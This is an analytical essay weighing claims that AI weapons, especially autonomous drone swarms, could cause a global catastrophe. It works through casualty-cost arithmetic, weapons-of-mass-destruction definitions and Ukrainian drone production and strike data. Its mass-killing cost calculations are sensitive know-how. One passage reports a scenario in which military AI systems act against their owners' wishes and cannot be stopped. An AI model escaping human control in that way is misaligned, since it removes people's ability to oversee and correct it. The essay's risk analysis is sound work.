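# Whether AI weapons could cause a global catastrophe, and whether the danger grows with AI progress

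## What AI weapons are and how they are said to threaten humanity

AI weapons are weapons that artificial intelligence helps to guide, aim or design. The kind that draws most attention is the autonomous weapon, which, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke trace such weapons back to the homing torpedoes of the Second World War, and dozens of countries have for years protected warships with guns that automatically fire on incoming missiles. Newer examples are small armed drones with enough onboard computing power to recognise a target, and swarms of drones that coordinate with one another towards a shared objective.

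Since 2015 a number of AI researchers have argued that AI weapons could kill very large numbers of people. Some also argue that these weapons could match nuclear weapons, set off a nuclear war or threaten human survival, and that the danger grows with each advance in AI. Other analysts, including some who have worked on defence policy, answer that limits on production, defences, deterrence and a lack of motive keep the danger much smaller. The two sides are often arguing about different things, partly because "AI weapon" can mean several different machines and "catastrophe" can mean anything from a million deaths to human extinction.

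### Degrees of autonomy

A person operating a remotely piloted drone watches through its camera, picks the target and steers. With some newer drones, the operator still picks the target, but the drone steers itself on the final approach so that it can still hit if jamming cuts the radio link. With a fully autonomous weapon, people decide where and when to release it and what kinds of target it may attack, and the weapon then searches for targets and chooses which to attack. Israel's Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and attacks radars, is an early example.

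The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further input, even if an operator is watching and can call it off, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). American officials say a human is "on the loop" when an operator supervises the weapon in this way and "out of the loop" when nobody does, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.

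There is no international definition of AI weapons yet. The closest is in the *Rolling text* (2025) of a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, where governments provisionally describe a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. Governments have argued for two years over whether to include the word "identify". *Target Selection by Machines*, a commentary from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, treats selection as the deciding feature because it separates autonomous weapons from software that advises a human and from weapons that strike a target a human has already chosen. By that test, a drone that guides itself only on its final approach is not an autonomous weapon, provided the operator really did choose the particular target.

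That proviso is hard to check from outside. The usual example of a fully autonomous attack on people is Libya in 2020, where a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone may have hunted retreating soldiers. Maas and colleagues report only that a UN document suggested this happened. They add that drones capable of full autonomy have flown in Ukraine, but no one has been able to establish which mode they were in. It is easier to count the systems that can attack autonomously than the times they have done so. A 2017 survey cited by Maas and colleagues found 49 deployed systems that could engage targets without human involvement.

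American terminology is also changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and to review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The analysis proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* prefers tighter wording to a new scheme, and criticizes the interchangeable use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous".

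Several military uses of AI are not autonomous weapons at all, though they turn up in the same arguments:

- Targeting advice. Israel's Lavender system gives residents a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person becomes a target, as Grey and Segerie (2025) recount in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter. People still order the attack. Grey and Segerie point out, however, that operators with only seconds to check a suggestion tend to accept it, so the human decision may be thin.
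- Command. Here AI reads intelligence, recommends plans or helps to run nuclear early warning.
- Weapons research, where AI helps scientists to develop new weapons, with biological ones the main worry.
- Cyberweapons, which damage computers and whatever the computers control.

The difference matters because the cost of a million drones is irrelevant to the risk of a faulty missile warning, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender.

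Even among autonomous weapons, only some could massacre civilians. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts them by whether they attack people, crewed military vehicles and bases, or other autonomous weapons. Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, considers those aimed at crewed vehicles and bases less worrying in themselves because their targets are more likely to be legitimate. The argument that autonomous weapons could be used for mass killing is about those built to attack people.

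### The open letter, the film and the reply

The claim reached a wide public on 28 July 2015, when the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh presented an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people had signed by the next day. The count later passed 34,000. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which left out cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, do not need rare and costly materials. Once one major power built them, others would follow, factories would mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", available to terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful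 human control.

They gave no death toll. The harms they named were assassination, subduing populations, destabilising nations and selectively killing an ethnic group, none of which is necessarily global. The comparison with weapons of mass destruction became prominent later, mainly through "Slaughterbots", an eight-minute film that Russell and the Future of Life Institute released in November 2017, during UN talks in Geneva. In the film, armed forces build tiny drones that identify people by their faces and kill them. Terrorists get hold of the drones and carry out massacres around the world. The film drew more than two million views within weeks.

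Paul Scharre, who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, replied in December with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), an article that called the film good propaganda and a poor argument. Scharre held that its plot depends on four assumptions, which Robert Marks quotes in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018):

1. States will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction.
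2. No effective defence against them exists.
3. States cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
4. Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre rated these as somewhere between questionable and "completely fanciful". The film's scenario needs all four to hold at once. If each had an even chance, independently of the others, the scenario would have a one in sixteen chance of happening. But a government that used such drones against an enemy city, or against a minority at home, would need only mass production and weak defences. Scharre also concedes that nobody can stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, since the underlying technology is already everywhere. So the objection applies to terrorists with military swarms, but not to state massacres or small terrorist attacks.

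Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and colleagues published a detailed rebuttal. In a further reply, published by CNAS in 2018, Scharre observed that people who agree on what the technology can do may still disagree sharply about how societies will react to it. That still seems right. Russell told Breaking Defense (2019) that the technology for a working prototype existed and that the barrier was mass production, which is the first item on Scharre's list. He proposed a treaty with inspections, which could not stop everyone who wanted a few drones but could keep countries and companies from openly building swarms. Choussat (2026), restating the case for concern, also holds that most of the necessary technology already exists.

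On 21 November 2026 the 128 states in the UN convention on inhumane conventional weapons ended a review conference without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, although campaigners counted 98 states in favour of binding rules or open to them. The convention works by consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" during a night of redrafting. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "instrument" that may not be legally binding. Any estimate of the danger therefore has to assume that this convention will put no new legal limit on production for at least the next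 two years.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

Four terms recur in these arguments, and a weapon can easily earn one of them without earning the next.

"Mass casualties" has no fixed number. A few hundred deaths in a single attack would satisfy most people who use the phrase.

"Weapon of mass destruction" is harder to define. Lawyers and governments usually classify these weapons by type: nuclear, biological, chemical and, in many lists, radiological. Sarin, a nerve agent, therefore qualifies, even though the cult that released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people. Aguirre instead counts a weapon as one of mass destruction if it lets one person, with very little support, directly cause many deaths. Rifles and tanks fail this test because the number of people they kill rises roughly in line with the number of people using them. A swarm of autonomous anti-personnel drones would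 pass, since one person could release thousands. The main argument for treating swarms as something new is about how few people an attack requires more than how many it kills.

Definitions of a global catastrophe differ in how much harm they require. Nick Bostrom and Milan Cirkovic, in an early and influential definition, thought that 10,000 deaths might well not qualify, but that ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss clearly would. Maas and colleagues set a threshold between the two death tolls, at one million or more deaths from one event or a directly connected series, within a few years and across several regions of the world. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for harms that affect about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people today, though they count everyone affected and not only the dead. Writers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about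 whether AI weapons are a catastrophic risk. The one-million threshold is the most useful for weapons because it is low enough to include disasters well short of nuclear war.

An existential catastrophe is one from which humanity never recovers, and extinction is the clearest example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also includes permanent dystopia. This changes what kind of evidence is relevant, because a permanent tyranny could qualify even if it killed few people.

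The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn thinks drone swarms could do as much harm as the Hiroshima bomb, though not as much as most modern nuclear weapons. The bomb killed at least 140,000 people. A swarm attack with that toll would far exceed the threshold for a mass-casualty event, and the swarm would be a weapon of mass destruction by Aguirre's test. The attack would still not be a global catastrophe, because the toll is about a seventh of the one-million line and all the deaths would be in one city. Attackers would need seven or eight such attacks, spread over several regions, to cross the line, and nearly 60,000 to kill everyone alive.

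### Three routes to catastrophe

The simplest way AI weapons could cause a catastrophe is for drones to kill enough people directly. Aguirre reckons that if small drones cost about a hundred dollars each, a swarm could cost about as much as a nuclear strike on a city and would be far cheaper to develop. He adds that a swarm leaves buildings and farmland intact, so it suits a conqueror who wants the territory. It can also select victims by uniform, face or ethnic group. Commanders could use this ability to spare children and the wounded, or to ease the consciences of people who would refuse to kill at random.

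Maas and colleagues take seriously the possibility that drone swarms could kill on a global scale, but judge it unlikely in the near term. They argue that too few suitable drones existed and that states that want to destroy cities already have weapons that can do so. Their production figures date from 2019 and 2020, before most of the war in Ukraine, so their claim about the number of drones needs checking against newer data.

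AI weapons could also cause a catastrophe by leading to a larger war in which other weapons, above all nuclear ones, cause most of the deaths. People have proposed several ways this could happen. Leaders who can attack without risking their own soldiers may attack more readily. Autonomous systems on opposing sides may react to each other faster than people can intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "flash war", after the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes. A state whose AI could find hidden missiles and submarines might be tempted to launch a disarming strike, which aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used, or the enemy might fear one. Much of this concerns AI used in command and intelligence rather than in armed drones.

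Maas and colleagues think the nuclear route has a much higher potential for global catastrophe. A rough calculation by Aguirre shows why a small effect would be enough. Aguirre puts the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades at 0.5 to 20 per cent, and the deaths in its first year at one to seven billion. If AI weapons raised that chance by a tenth, it would rise by 0.05 to 2 percentage points, which means 500,000 expected deaths at the low end and 140 million at the high end. No plausible saving of soldiers' lives would offset the upper figure. But Aguirre assumes the one-tenth increase without deriving it from evidence, and the danger from this route depends mainly on whether automation makes war more likely, and by how much.

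The remaining threat concerns who controls the weapons. In one version, armed forces hand decisions to AI systems until the systems act against their owners' wishes and people cannot stop them. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why a government might accept this risk. Leaders who believed they faced a 99 per cent chance of losing a war might prefer a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their machines, even if everyone else on Earth shared that second risk. These numbers are only illustrative.

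In the other version, a tyrant has perfect control of the weapons. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire, feel pity or change sides. Autonomous weapons would do none of these things. Aguirre describes the resulting dilemma for designers. If a weapon can refuse unlawful orders, it might refuse lawful ones too. Making it unable to refuse guards against rebellion, but also removes one of the old obstacles to atrocity and so makes the weapon more useful to a despot.

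### The claim that the danger grows with AI

AI weapons could be dangerous without becoming more dangerous as AI improves. For instance, if factory output limits the scale of a drone massacre, better software may do little to increase the danger.

Those who believe the danger grows with AI progress usually say so in general terms. "More capable AI systems create larger-scale risks," Grey and Segerie write. They also draw rising curves, but label them as illustrative, so the curves add no evidence. Aguirre gives reasons. Nuclear weapons have roughly stopped improving, while autonomous weapons should keep getting cheaper and more effective. The source of danger shifts from incompetence in early versions to competence in later ones. Their behaviour should also become harder to predict, because a weapon that fights other autonomous weapons does better if the enemy cannot predict it, and its owner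 may not be able to predict it either.

These reasons sometimes conflict. If early weapons are dangerous because they make mistakes, progress that removes the mistakes could reduce the danger for a while before it rises. AI also improves the systems that shoot drones down. A disarming strike would probably depend on one state's lead over its rivals in AI, and any amount of general progress could occur without giving any state a lead.

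Someone who wants to judge the whole claim has to settle a series of narrower questions, and the order matters because the early answers limit the later ones:

1. How many people could autonomous drones kill, given what they cost and how often they succeed?
2. Do those estimates survive comparison with Ukraine, where both sides have used drones in enormous numbers?
3. Are defences keeping pace, at a price the defender can afford?
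4. Who would want to use such weapons for mass killing, and what holds them back?
5. Could AI expose enough of a country's nuclear forces to make a disarming strike look possible?
6. Does automation make wars more likely to start, or to spread once they have started?
7. Is there a credible path from any of this to extinction or a permanent tyranny?
8. Which of the answers change as AI advances, and in which direction?

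## Estimating how many people autonomous drones could kill

Published estimates of a drone massacre differ enormously, but nearly all of them come down to two lines of arithmetic:

deaths = weapons launched × share that reach and kill a target

cost per death = cost per weapon launched ÷ that share

The share of drones that kill someone is the success rate of the whole attack, so a drone that breaks down, never arrives, finds nobody or only wounds someone counts as a failure.

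### Aguirre's estimate

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, written in 2020, Aguirre supposes that mass production could soon cut the price of a small anti-personnel drone to $100. He doubles this to cover delivery and assumes that half the drones kill their target. Each death then costs $200 ÷ 0.5, or $400, so killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million.

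The result depends heavily on the success rate. The table keeps Aguirre's $200 per weapon and changes only the share that succeed.

| Success rate | Cost per death | 100,000 deaths | One million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $400 | 200,000 drones, $40 million | 2 million drones, $400 million |
| 5% | $4,000 | 2 million drones, $400 million | 20 million drones, $4 billion |
| 1% | $20,000 | 10 million drones, $2 billion | 100 million drones, $20 billion |

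A large military power could afford the drones in any row of this table. The number of drones needed is a bigger obstacle, at least in the bottom row, and so is getting them all to where people are.

All three of Aguirre's inputs are guesses. The $100 drone price is a forecast about near-future manufacturing. Choussat (2026), an analyst at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, estimates that the small attack drones now in use cost about $500, and that the add-on that lets one find its target after losing contact with its pilot costs about $500 more. If a drone costs $1,000 and delivery doubles that, as Aguirre assumes, each death costs $4,000 even if half the drones succeed. A tenfold error in the price changes the estimate as much as a tenfold error in the success rate.

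The cost of delivery is just as uncertain. Aguirre assumes that delivering a drone costs as much as the drone. In the 2018 paper *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Alexey Turchin expects delivery to cost more than the drones themselves, because small drones cannot fly far. If delivery cost five times as much as the drone, Aguirre's $400 would become $1,200.

### Why the success rate is so uncertain

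Aguirre gives no reason for choosing 50 per cent. To kill someone, a drone has to arrive in working order, get past any defences, find a person whom no other drone has already attacked, and wound that person fatally. If each of these four stages succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the overall rate is 41 per cent, close to Aguirre's figure. If each succeeds half the time, the rate is about 6 per cent, and at 30 per cent per stage it is below 1 per cent. People who disagree only moderately about each stage can therefore reach overall rates that differ by a factor of fifty. Choussat reports that three-quarters of some types of drone now in production never reach their targets, which alone would limit the overall rate for those types to 25 per cent.

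A sceptical reader commenting on Aguirre's essay argued for a low rate. The reader wrote that most people are in a building or a vehicle at any moment. An attack on those outdoors would be loud and visible, the alarm would spread by phone within minutes, and everyone else would stay inside until the drones ran out of power. The reader added that only a state could obtain hundreds of thousands of autonomous drones, because that would be a significant industrial order. Aguirre replied that this was highly speculative, since the reader was assuming that the weapons would improve little and that defenders would protect every soft target. This is a reasonable objection to some of the reader's other suggestions, such as covered pavements and anti-drone fixtures in crowded places. It is a weaker objection to the point about buildings, because people are already indoors most of the time without any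 preparation.

The number of people the drones can reach also limits the death toll. If a tenth of a city of one million people are outdoors and the drones cannot reach the rest, the attack cannot kill more than 100,000 people, however many drones the attacker buys. Choussat thinks drones able to search inside buildings already exist or nearly do, though at prices well above $100. An attacker therefore may not yet be able to buy drones that reach people indoors at Aguirre's price.

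The arithmetic also overestimates deaths when there are so many drones that several often target the same person. Suppose that drones pick their victims at random and that any one of them would kill its target if acting alone. If there were as many drones as people, they would kill only 63 per cent of the population, since many people would be targeted by two or more drones and others by none. The overestimate is small when the attack aims to kill a small part of the population. In Aguirre's example, set in a city of one million, correcting for it would reduce the deaths by about 5 per cent. But killing 99 per cent of a city's population would take 4.6 drones per resident.

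Drones that coordinated perfectly would avoid this waste, but most published estimates simply assume such coordination. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) calls swarming "not yet a fully mature class of technology", though it notes that developers report steady progress.

### Whether a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for a US Air Force research centre, makes the most careful argument that they are. He cites an earlier count that found 20 definitions of the term within the US government. None of them settles the question, so he asks why governments treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons separately from others. He finds three reasons: they can do far more harm than other weapons, their users cannot confine the harm to soldiers, and they kill by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

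Swarms clearly do not kill by unusual means. Kallenborn holds that they meet the test of harm, because a state can add drones until the swarm can kill enough people to pass any threshold. On sparing civilians, he considers a swarm morally no different from any other long-range weapon if people choose its targets. But if an armed swarm is fully autonomous, meaning that the drones move and select targets by themselves, current software cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. He concludes that only armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction.

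Kallenborn's argument about harm is weaker than it looks, because enough rifles would also pass any threshold. Only Aguirre's test, which is based on how few people an attack requires, distinguishes drones from rifles. Kallenborn's argument about civilians is also odd. He accepts that software may one day tell soldiers from civilians, but a swarm that could do so would no longer meet his moral test, even if its owner used that ability to target civilians. Aguirre's definition seems more useful for judging how many people a swarm could kill.

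Kallenborn acknowledges the lack of evidence. In a shorter version for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, he writes that the exact harm is "highly context dependent". When he wrote, he knew of no attack by a true swarm. The closest case was in January 2018, when rebels attacked Russian bases in Syria with drones that did not coordinate with each other. The rebels claimed to have destroyed a $400 million missile launcher, while Russia said it had stopped every drone. The number of drones is also uncertain, as Kallenborn gives ten in one account and 13 in the other, and Turchin gives 31.

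Kallenborn puts the upper limit for drone swarms at roughly the Hiroshima bomb. His *In Defense of 'WMD'* ranks them beside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps low-yield nuclear ones. *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, a summary of a talk he gave to START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, specifies that the biological weapons are the non-contagious kind. His working threshold for mass destruction is a swarm of 1,000 armed drones, which he calls a heuristic that needs proper modelling. At one death per drone, such a swarm could kill at most 1,000 people. Matching the 140,000 deaths at Hiroshima would take 280,000 drones at Aguirre's success rate of 50 per cent, or 14 million at 1 per cent. Even chemical weapons, which nobody disputes are weapons of mass destruction, killed about 90,000 people in the whole of the First World War, according to Kallenborn's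 study.

People use these totals loosely. In the film "Slaughterbots", for example, a fictional manufacturer boasts that $25 million of drones can wipe out half a city. At Aguirre's $400 a death, $25 million of drones would kill 62,500 people, or half of a city of 125,000.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Aguirre argues that a swarm could match a nuclear weapon on cost. He compares it with a 100-kiloton warhead detonated over central San Francisco, which would kill an estimated 200,000 people, and prices warheads at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars each. Maas and colleagues checked this comparison against published cost estimates for particular weapons. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, a Minuteman III missile with three warheads $48.5 million, and a North Korean warhead between $18 million and $53 million. They concluded that swarms would be less cost-effective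 than most existing weapons of mass destruction, "but not dramatically so".

At their prices, if every warhead killed 200,000 people, the cost per death (Aguirre's measure) would be about $25 for the B61, $80 for the Minuteman and $90 to $265 for the North Korean warhead. These figures are crude because the weapons differ in power and only the Minuteman price includes the means of delivery. Still, they show how much the mild verdict depends on Aguirre's success rate. At that rate, drones cost $400 per death, about 1.5 to 16 times as much as the nuclear weapons, but at a success rate of 1 per cent they would cost 75 to 800 times as much.

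Maas and colleagues also quote a 1969 UN study that put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at $2,000 with conventional weapons and $800 with nuclear ones. They consider these figures outdated. The figures also aren't comparable with Aguirre's $400, because they are in 1969 dollars and casualties normally include the wounded.

The price of one more warhead is the right comparison only for a state that already has a nuclear programme. A state without one would first have to spend billions on development and obtain fissile material, which other governments watch closely. For such a state, $4 billion of drones might seem cheap, because in theory they could kill a million people at a 5 per cent success rate. Aguirre's claim that swarms would be much cheaper to develop is stronger than the claim that they would be as cheap to use. The economic argument therefore applies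 mostly to countries without nuclear weapons.

### From one city to the world

Maas and colleagues judged swarms unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, more because of limited production than because of cost. A 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, predicted that armed forces worldwide would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Even if half of all attack drones killed one person each, reaching the paper's threshold of a million deaths would take 2 million of them, a thousand times the number forecast.

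The civilian market was much larger, at about 5 million drones in 2020. Two million drones is less than half of that year's sales, while the 100 million needed at a 1 per cent success rate is twenty years of sales at the 2020 rate. Maas and colleagues accepted that an attack on a global scale might become possible if the whole commercial industry turned to making weapons. The next section compares these pre-war figures with production since then.

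They also considered several objections to their argument. Fewer drones would be needed if each killed several people, although the supply of munitions would then become the limit. States preparing to fight an equally strong opponent might expand production quickly, and by 2020 the US Navy was already discussing how to deal with swarms of up to a million drones. Prices might also fall. These objections did not change their conclusion, partly because they expected swarms to add to, more than replace, the weapons that the strongest states can already use to destroy cities.

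Kallenborn thinks few countries could build the largest swarms. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he said that large numbers of simple quadcopters might well spread. But he expected only countries such as China, Russia and the United States, and perhaps some middling powers such as Turkey, to have swarms of a million drones operating on land, at sea and in the air.

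Turchin's paper covers the extreme case, in which drones kill everyone. He starts with a deliberately oversimplified model in which each drone costs $30, the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018, and always kills exactly one person. With the world's population rounded up to 10 billion, the drones would cost $300 billion, not counting delivery. He considers this too much even for a superpower, and estimates that one would plausibly spend at most $100 billion, based on the most expensive existing military projects.

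Turchin then calculates how cheap the drones would have to be. On a budget of $100 billion, they could cost at most $10 each, and none could fail. At $1 each, the same budget would buy ten drones per person, so a success rate of 10 per cent would be enough. Turchin thinks $1 is attainable. He starts with a bulk price of just under $10 and applies a standard manufacturing rule of thumb that a thousandfold rise in output cuts the unit cost about sevenfold, which gives about $1.30.

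This is the weakest part of the paper. A toy drone that costs $10 in bulk is not a weapon that finds people by itself, and we can't infer from the manufacturing rule that such a weapon will ever cost the same. Turchin also cited a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021, but Maas and colleagues give a figure of 5 million for 2020, less than a tenth of that. His model also ignores the possibility that several drones will choose the same person. Without perfect coordination, reaching 99 per cent of people would multiply the $300 billion by 4.6, to about $1.4 trillion. That figure still leaves out delivery and defences.

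The cost is higher still with Aguirre's inputs. Killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive would take 16 billion drones and cost $3.2 trillion, or $400 per person. At a 1 per cent success rate, it would cost $160 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

Turchin does not claim that such an attack is likely. He turns the usual objections into four conditions, all of which would have to hold before drone swarms became a global catastrophic risk:

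1. Progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can, lags behind progress in narrower AI and in manufacturing. Otherwise a far more powerful AI would arrive before anyone had built the swarms, and would be the larger concern.
2. Drones become extremely cheap to make, at less than $1 each.
3. Defences against drones fall behind.
4. The world's military posture favours building swarms as strategic weapons that can kill civilians.

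He puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 1 per cent but doesn't say how he arrived at the number. He thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a collapse of civilisation during a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. The conditions are more useful than the percentage because each can be checked separately. The second condition sets a maximum price, and the $500 that Choussat gives for today's attack drones is hundreds of times too high.

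### Deaths after the first attack

The estimates so far count only the people drones kill directly. Choussat argues that this misses most of the harm. In his scenario, many people die in the initial attack on a city, but the aftermath is "much worse". Some drones stay in the city and wait, so survivors are afraid to leave their homes and help cannot get in. For weeks, people cannot get food or basic medical care.

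Choussat gives no death toll for either the attack or the siege, but an example shows how deadly the siege would have to be to kill more people than the attack. If 200,000 drones attacked a city of one million people and half of them each killed one person, 100,000 people would die at once, and the siege would have to kill more than one in nine of the survivors. If only 5 per cent succeeded, the attack would kill 10,000, and the siege would have to kill just over 1 per cent of the survivors. That is still more than the share of the world's population that dies in a normal year, and the deaths would have to occur within a few weeks, but it is no longer far-fetched in a city full of untreated wounded and people who depend on regular medicine.

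The claim is most plausible when the first attack goes badly, partly because a drone that destroys itself in that attack cannot take part in a siege. A large force can be left waiting only if many drones arrived intact and found nobody.

The scenario's weak point is how long the siege can last. Choussat says the waiting drones last for days or weeks before their batteries fail. Most healthy adults can survive two or three weeks with very little food, though not without water. A siege of that length would kill the injured and the sick first. It would kill a large part of the general population only if the water supply also failed, or if the attacker could keep sending new drones into a city that was now expecting them.

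Readers of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, the version of Choussat's article on the forum LessWrong, raised other difficulties. Some pointed out that an ordinary siege or an attack on basic infrastructure can already do this to a city. One compared waiting drones to landmines, which defenders can use up by sending in decoys. Another said that people will live under nets and in shelters for a very long time if it keeps them safe. Choussat replied to the first point that an attacker can threaten far more people with a small quantity of drones than with ordinary munitions. That is a fair answer about how many weapons the attacker needs, but it does not show that the siege would kill more people than the attack.

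Choussat correctly points out that deaths from isolation are missing, and any estimate for a city should include them. But the claim that they would outnumber the direct deaths is a conjecture. It could easily be right if the attack were inefficient and the city lost its water supply, but wrong if the attack were efficient and the city organised relief within a week.

### Common errors in these estimates

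At a 5 per cent success rate, a million drones would kill 50,000 people. The most common mistake is to assume that every drone kills one person, so that a million drones would kill a million people. Turchin makes this assumption openly, as a starting point, but the $300 billion total is easy to repeat without mentioning it. An author who gives such a total without a success rate has in effect assumed 100 per cent.

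Another mistake is to leave out delivery. Multiplying a drone's retail price by the number of victims gives the cost of buying the drones, but not of getting them to their targets. Aguirre does double the price, but even that is too little if Turchin is right about delivery. Delivery also limits how many drones can arrive together, and more money does not necessarily remove that limit.

The last method is to work out the toll for one city and multiply it by a thousand. Russell, in the podcast with Kallenborn, called this scalability: with a thousand times as much hardware, a computer scientist expects to get a thousand times as much done. He suggested that a couple of hundred thousand drones could wipe out an entire city. By Aguirre's arithmetic, that is true of a city of 100,000 people, and a thousand such attacks would kill 100 million people and cost $40 billion. But web searches scale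 this way because one search does not make the next one harder. After the first drone attack, people in every other city would stay indoors, and their governments would start searching for launch sites and bombing factories. To kill 100 million people, the attacker would have to strike all thousand cities within hours of each other, using 200 million drones that no other government had noticed anyone building.

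## Checking the estimates against the war in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have launched millions of small drones at each other, so the war provides measurements of things that were guesses in the peacetime estimates. Two large limits are that nearly all the measurements come from Ukrainian officials and that human pilots steer most of the drones. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, usually single-use aircraft whose pilot sees through its camera.

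### Production

Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The same article reports that a deputy defence minister announced the plan for 7 million at a NATO conference. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine put the industry's capacity at more than 8 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year (*Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). By July, President Zelensky claimed that Ukraine was producing 10 million drones a year and had a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). An estimate from late November was 8 to 9 million FPVs for the year (RBC-Ukraine, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). These figures mix plans, capacity and output,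 and a government that needs foreign money has a reason to quote the largest, but even the lowest is far above the total for 2025.

The Russian totals are weaker evidence because they are Ukrainian intelligence estimates of an enemy's plans. Ukraine's General Staff said in April that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPVs in 2026, 3 million more than the year before, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones this year* (2026). That implies about 4 million in 2025. Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, later put the planned total at 7.3 million, according to Romanenko's *Russia deploying additional forces to counter Ukrainian UAVs* (2026).

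The figure for Russia's long-range drones is easier to check. Ukrinform's *Syrskyi* reports Syrskyi's estimate that Russia produces more than 400 a day, or about 146,000 a year at a steady rate. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Analysts record huge rise in Russian glide bomb, missile and drone strikes* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian state fundraising initiative counted more than 100,000 drones launched at Ukraine in 2025, compared with a CSIS estimate of about 15,000 for the previous two years combined. The production figure and the 2025 count both come from Ukraine, but they are consistent with each other.

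Maas and colleagues relied on a forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones in a decade. At the 2025 rate of production, Ukraine alone makes that many in under five hours. The forecasters did not anticipate small FPV drones. They were probably counting large reusable aircraft, since FPV drones appeared on the battlefield only in 2023, when Ukraine was short of artillery shells.

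Maas and colleagues give an example in which 2 million drones cause a million deaths. Ukraine's factories made that many drones in the first half of 2025, assuming they worked at an even pace. The argument that limited production would prevent such a catastrophe therefore no longer holds for a state that has turned its industry to drones. It still holds for most other countries. The United States, for example, makes only about 100,000 combat drones a year, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted by Euromaidan Press.

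### Drones used per casualty

Aguirre assumed that half of all drones would kill someone. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *"Army of Drones Bonus" program delivers results* that Ukrainian units recorded 819,737 strikes on video in 2025, and that nearly 240,000 of these killed or critically wounded a Russian soldier. In a statement titled *Denys Shmyhal*, the ministry had also announced that the armed forces would receive 3 million FPV drones by the end of that year. Dividing 3 million by 240,000 gives about 12.5 drones for each soldier killed or critically wounded, a success rate of about 8 per cent.

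| Ukraine, 2025 | Drones per result | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killed or critically wounded, from 4 million drones made | 17 | 6% |
| Soldiers killed or critically wounded, from 3 million FPVs delivered | 12.5 | 8% |
| Verified strikes on any target, from 3 million FPVs delivered | 3.7 | 27% |
| Aguirre's assumption (deaths) | 2 | 50% |

The 8 per cent figure is probably too low, mainly because pilots aimed most of these drones at something other than a soldier. Of the verified strikes, 29 per cent hit personnel, and the rest hit vehicles, other drones, equipment and positions. If drones aimed at soldiers succeeded as often as those aimed at other targets, about 27 per cent of the drones aimed at soldiers killed or critically wounded someone. Some of the 3 million drones were also still in storage at the end of the year. In addition, the rules for counting are strict. According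 to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, if a drone flies into a dugout with seven soldiers inside, the strike does not count unless someone records the bodies.

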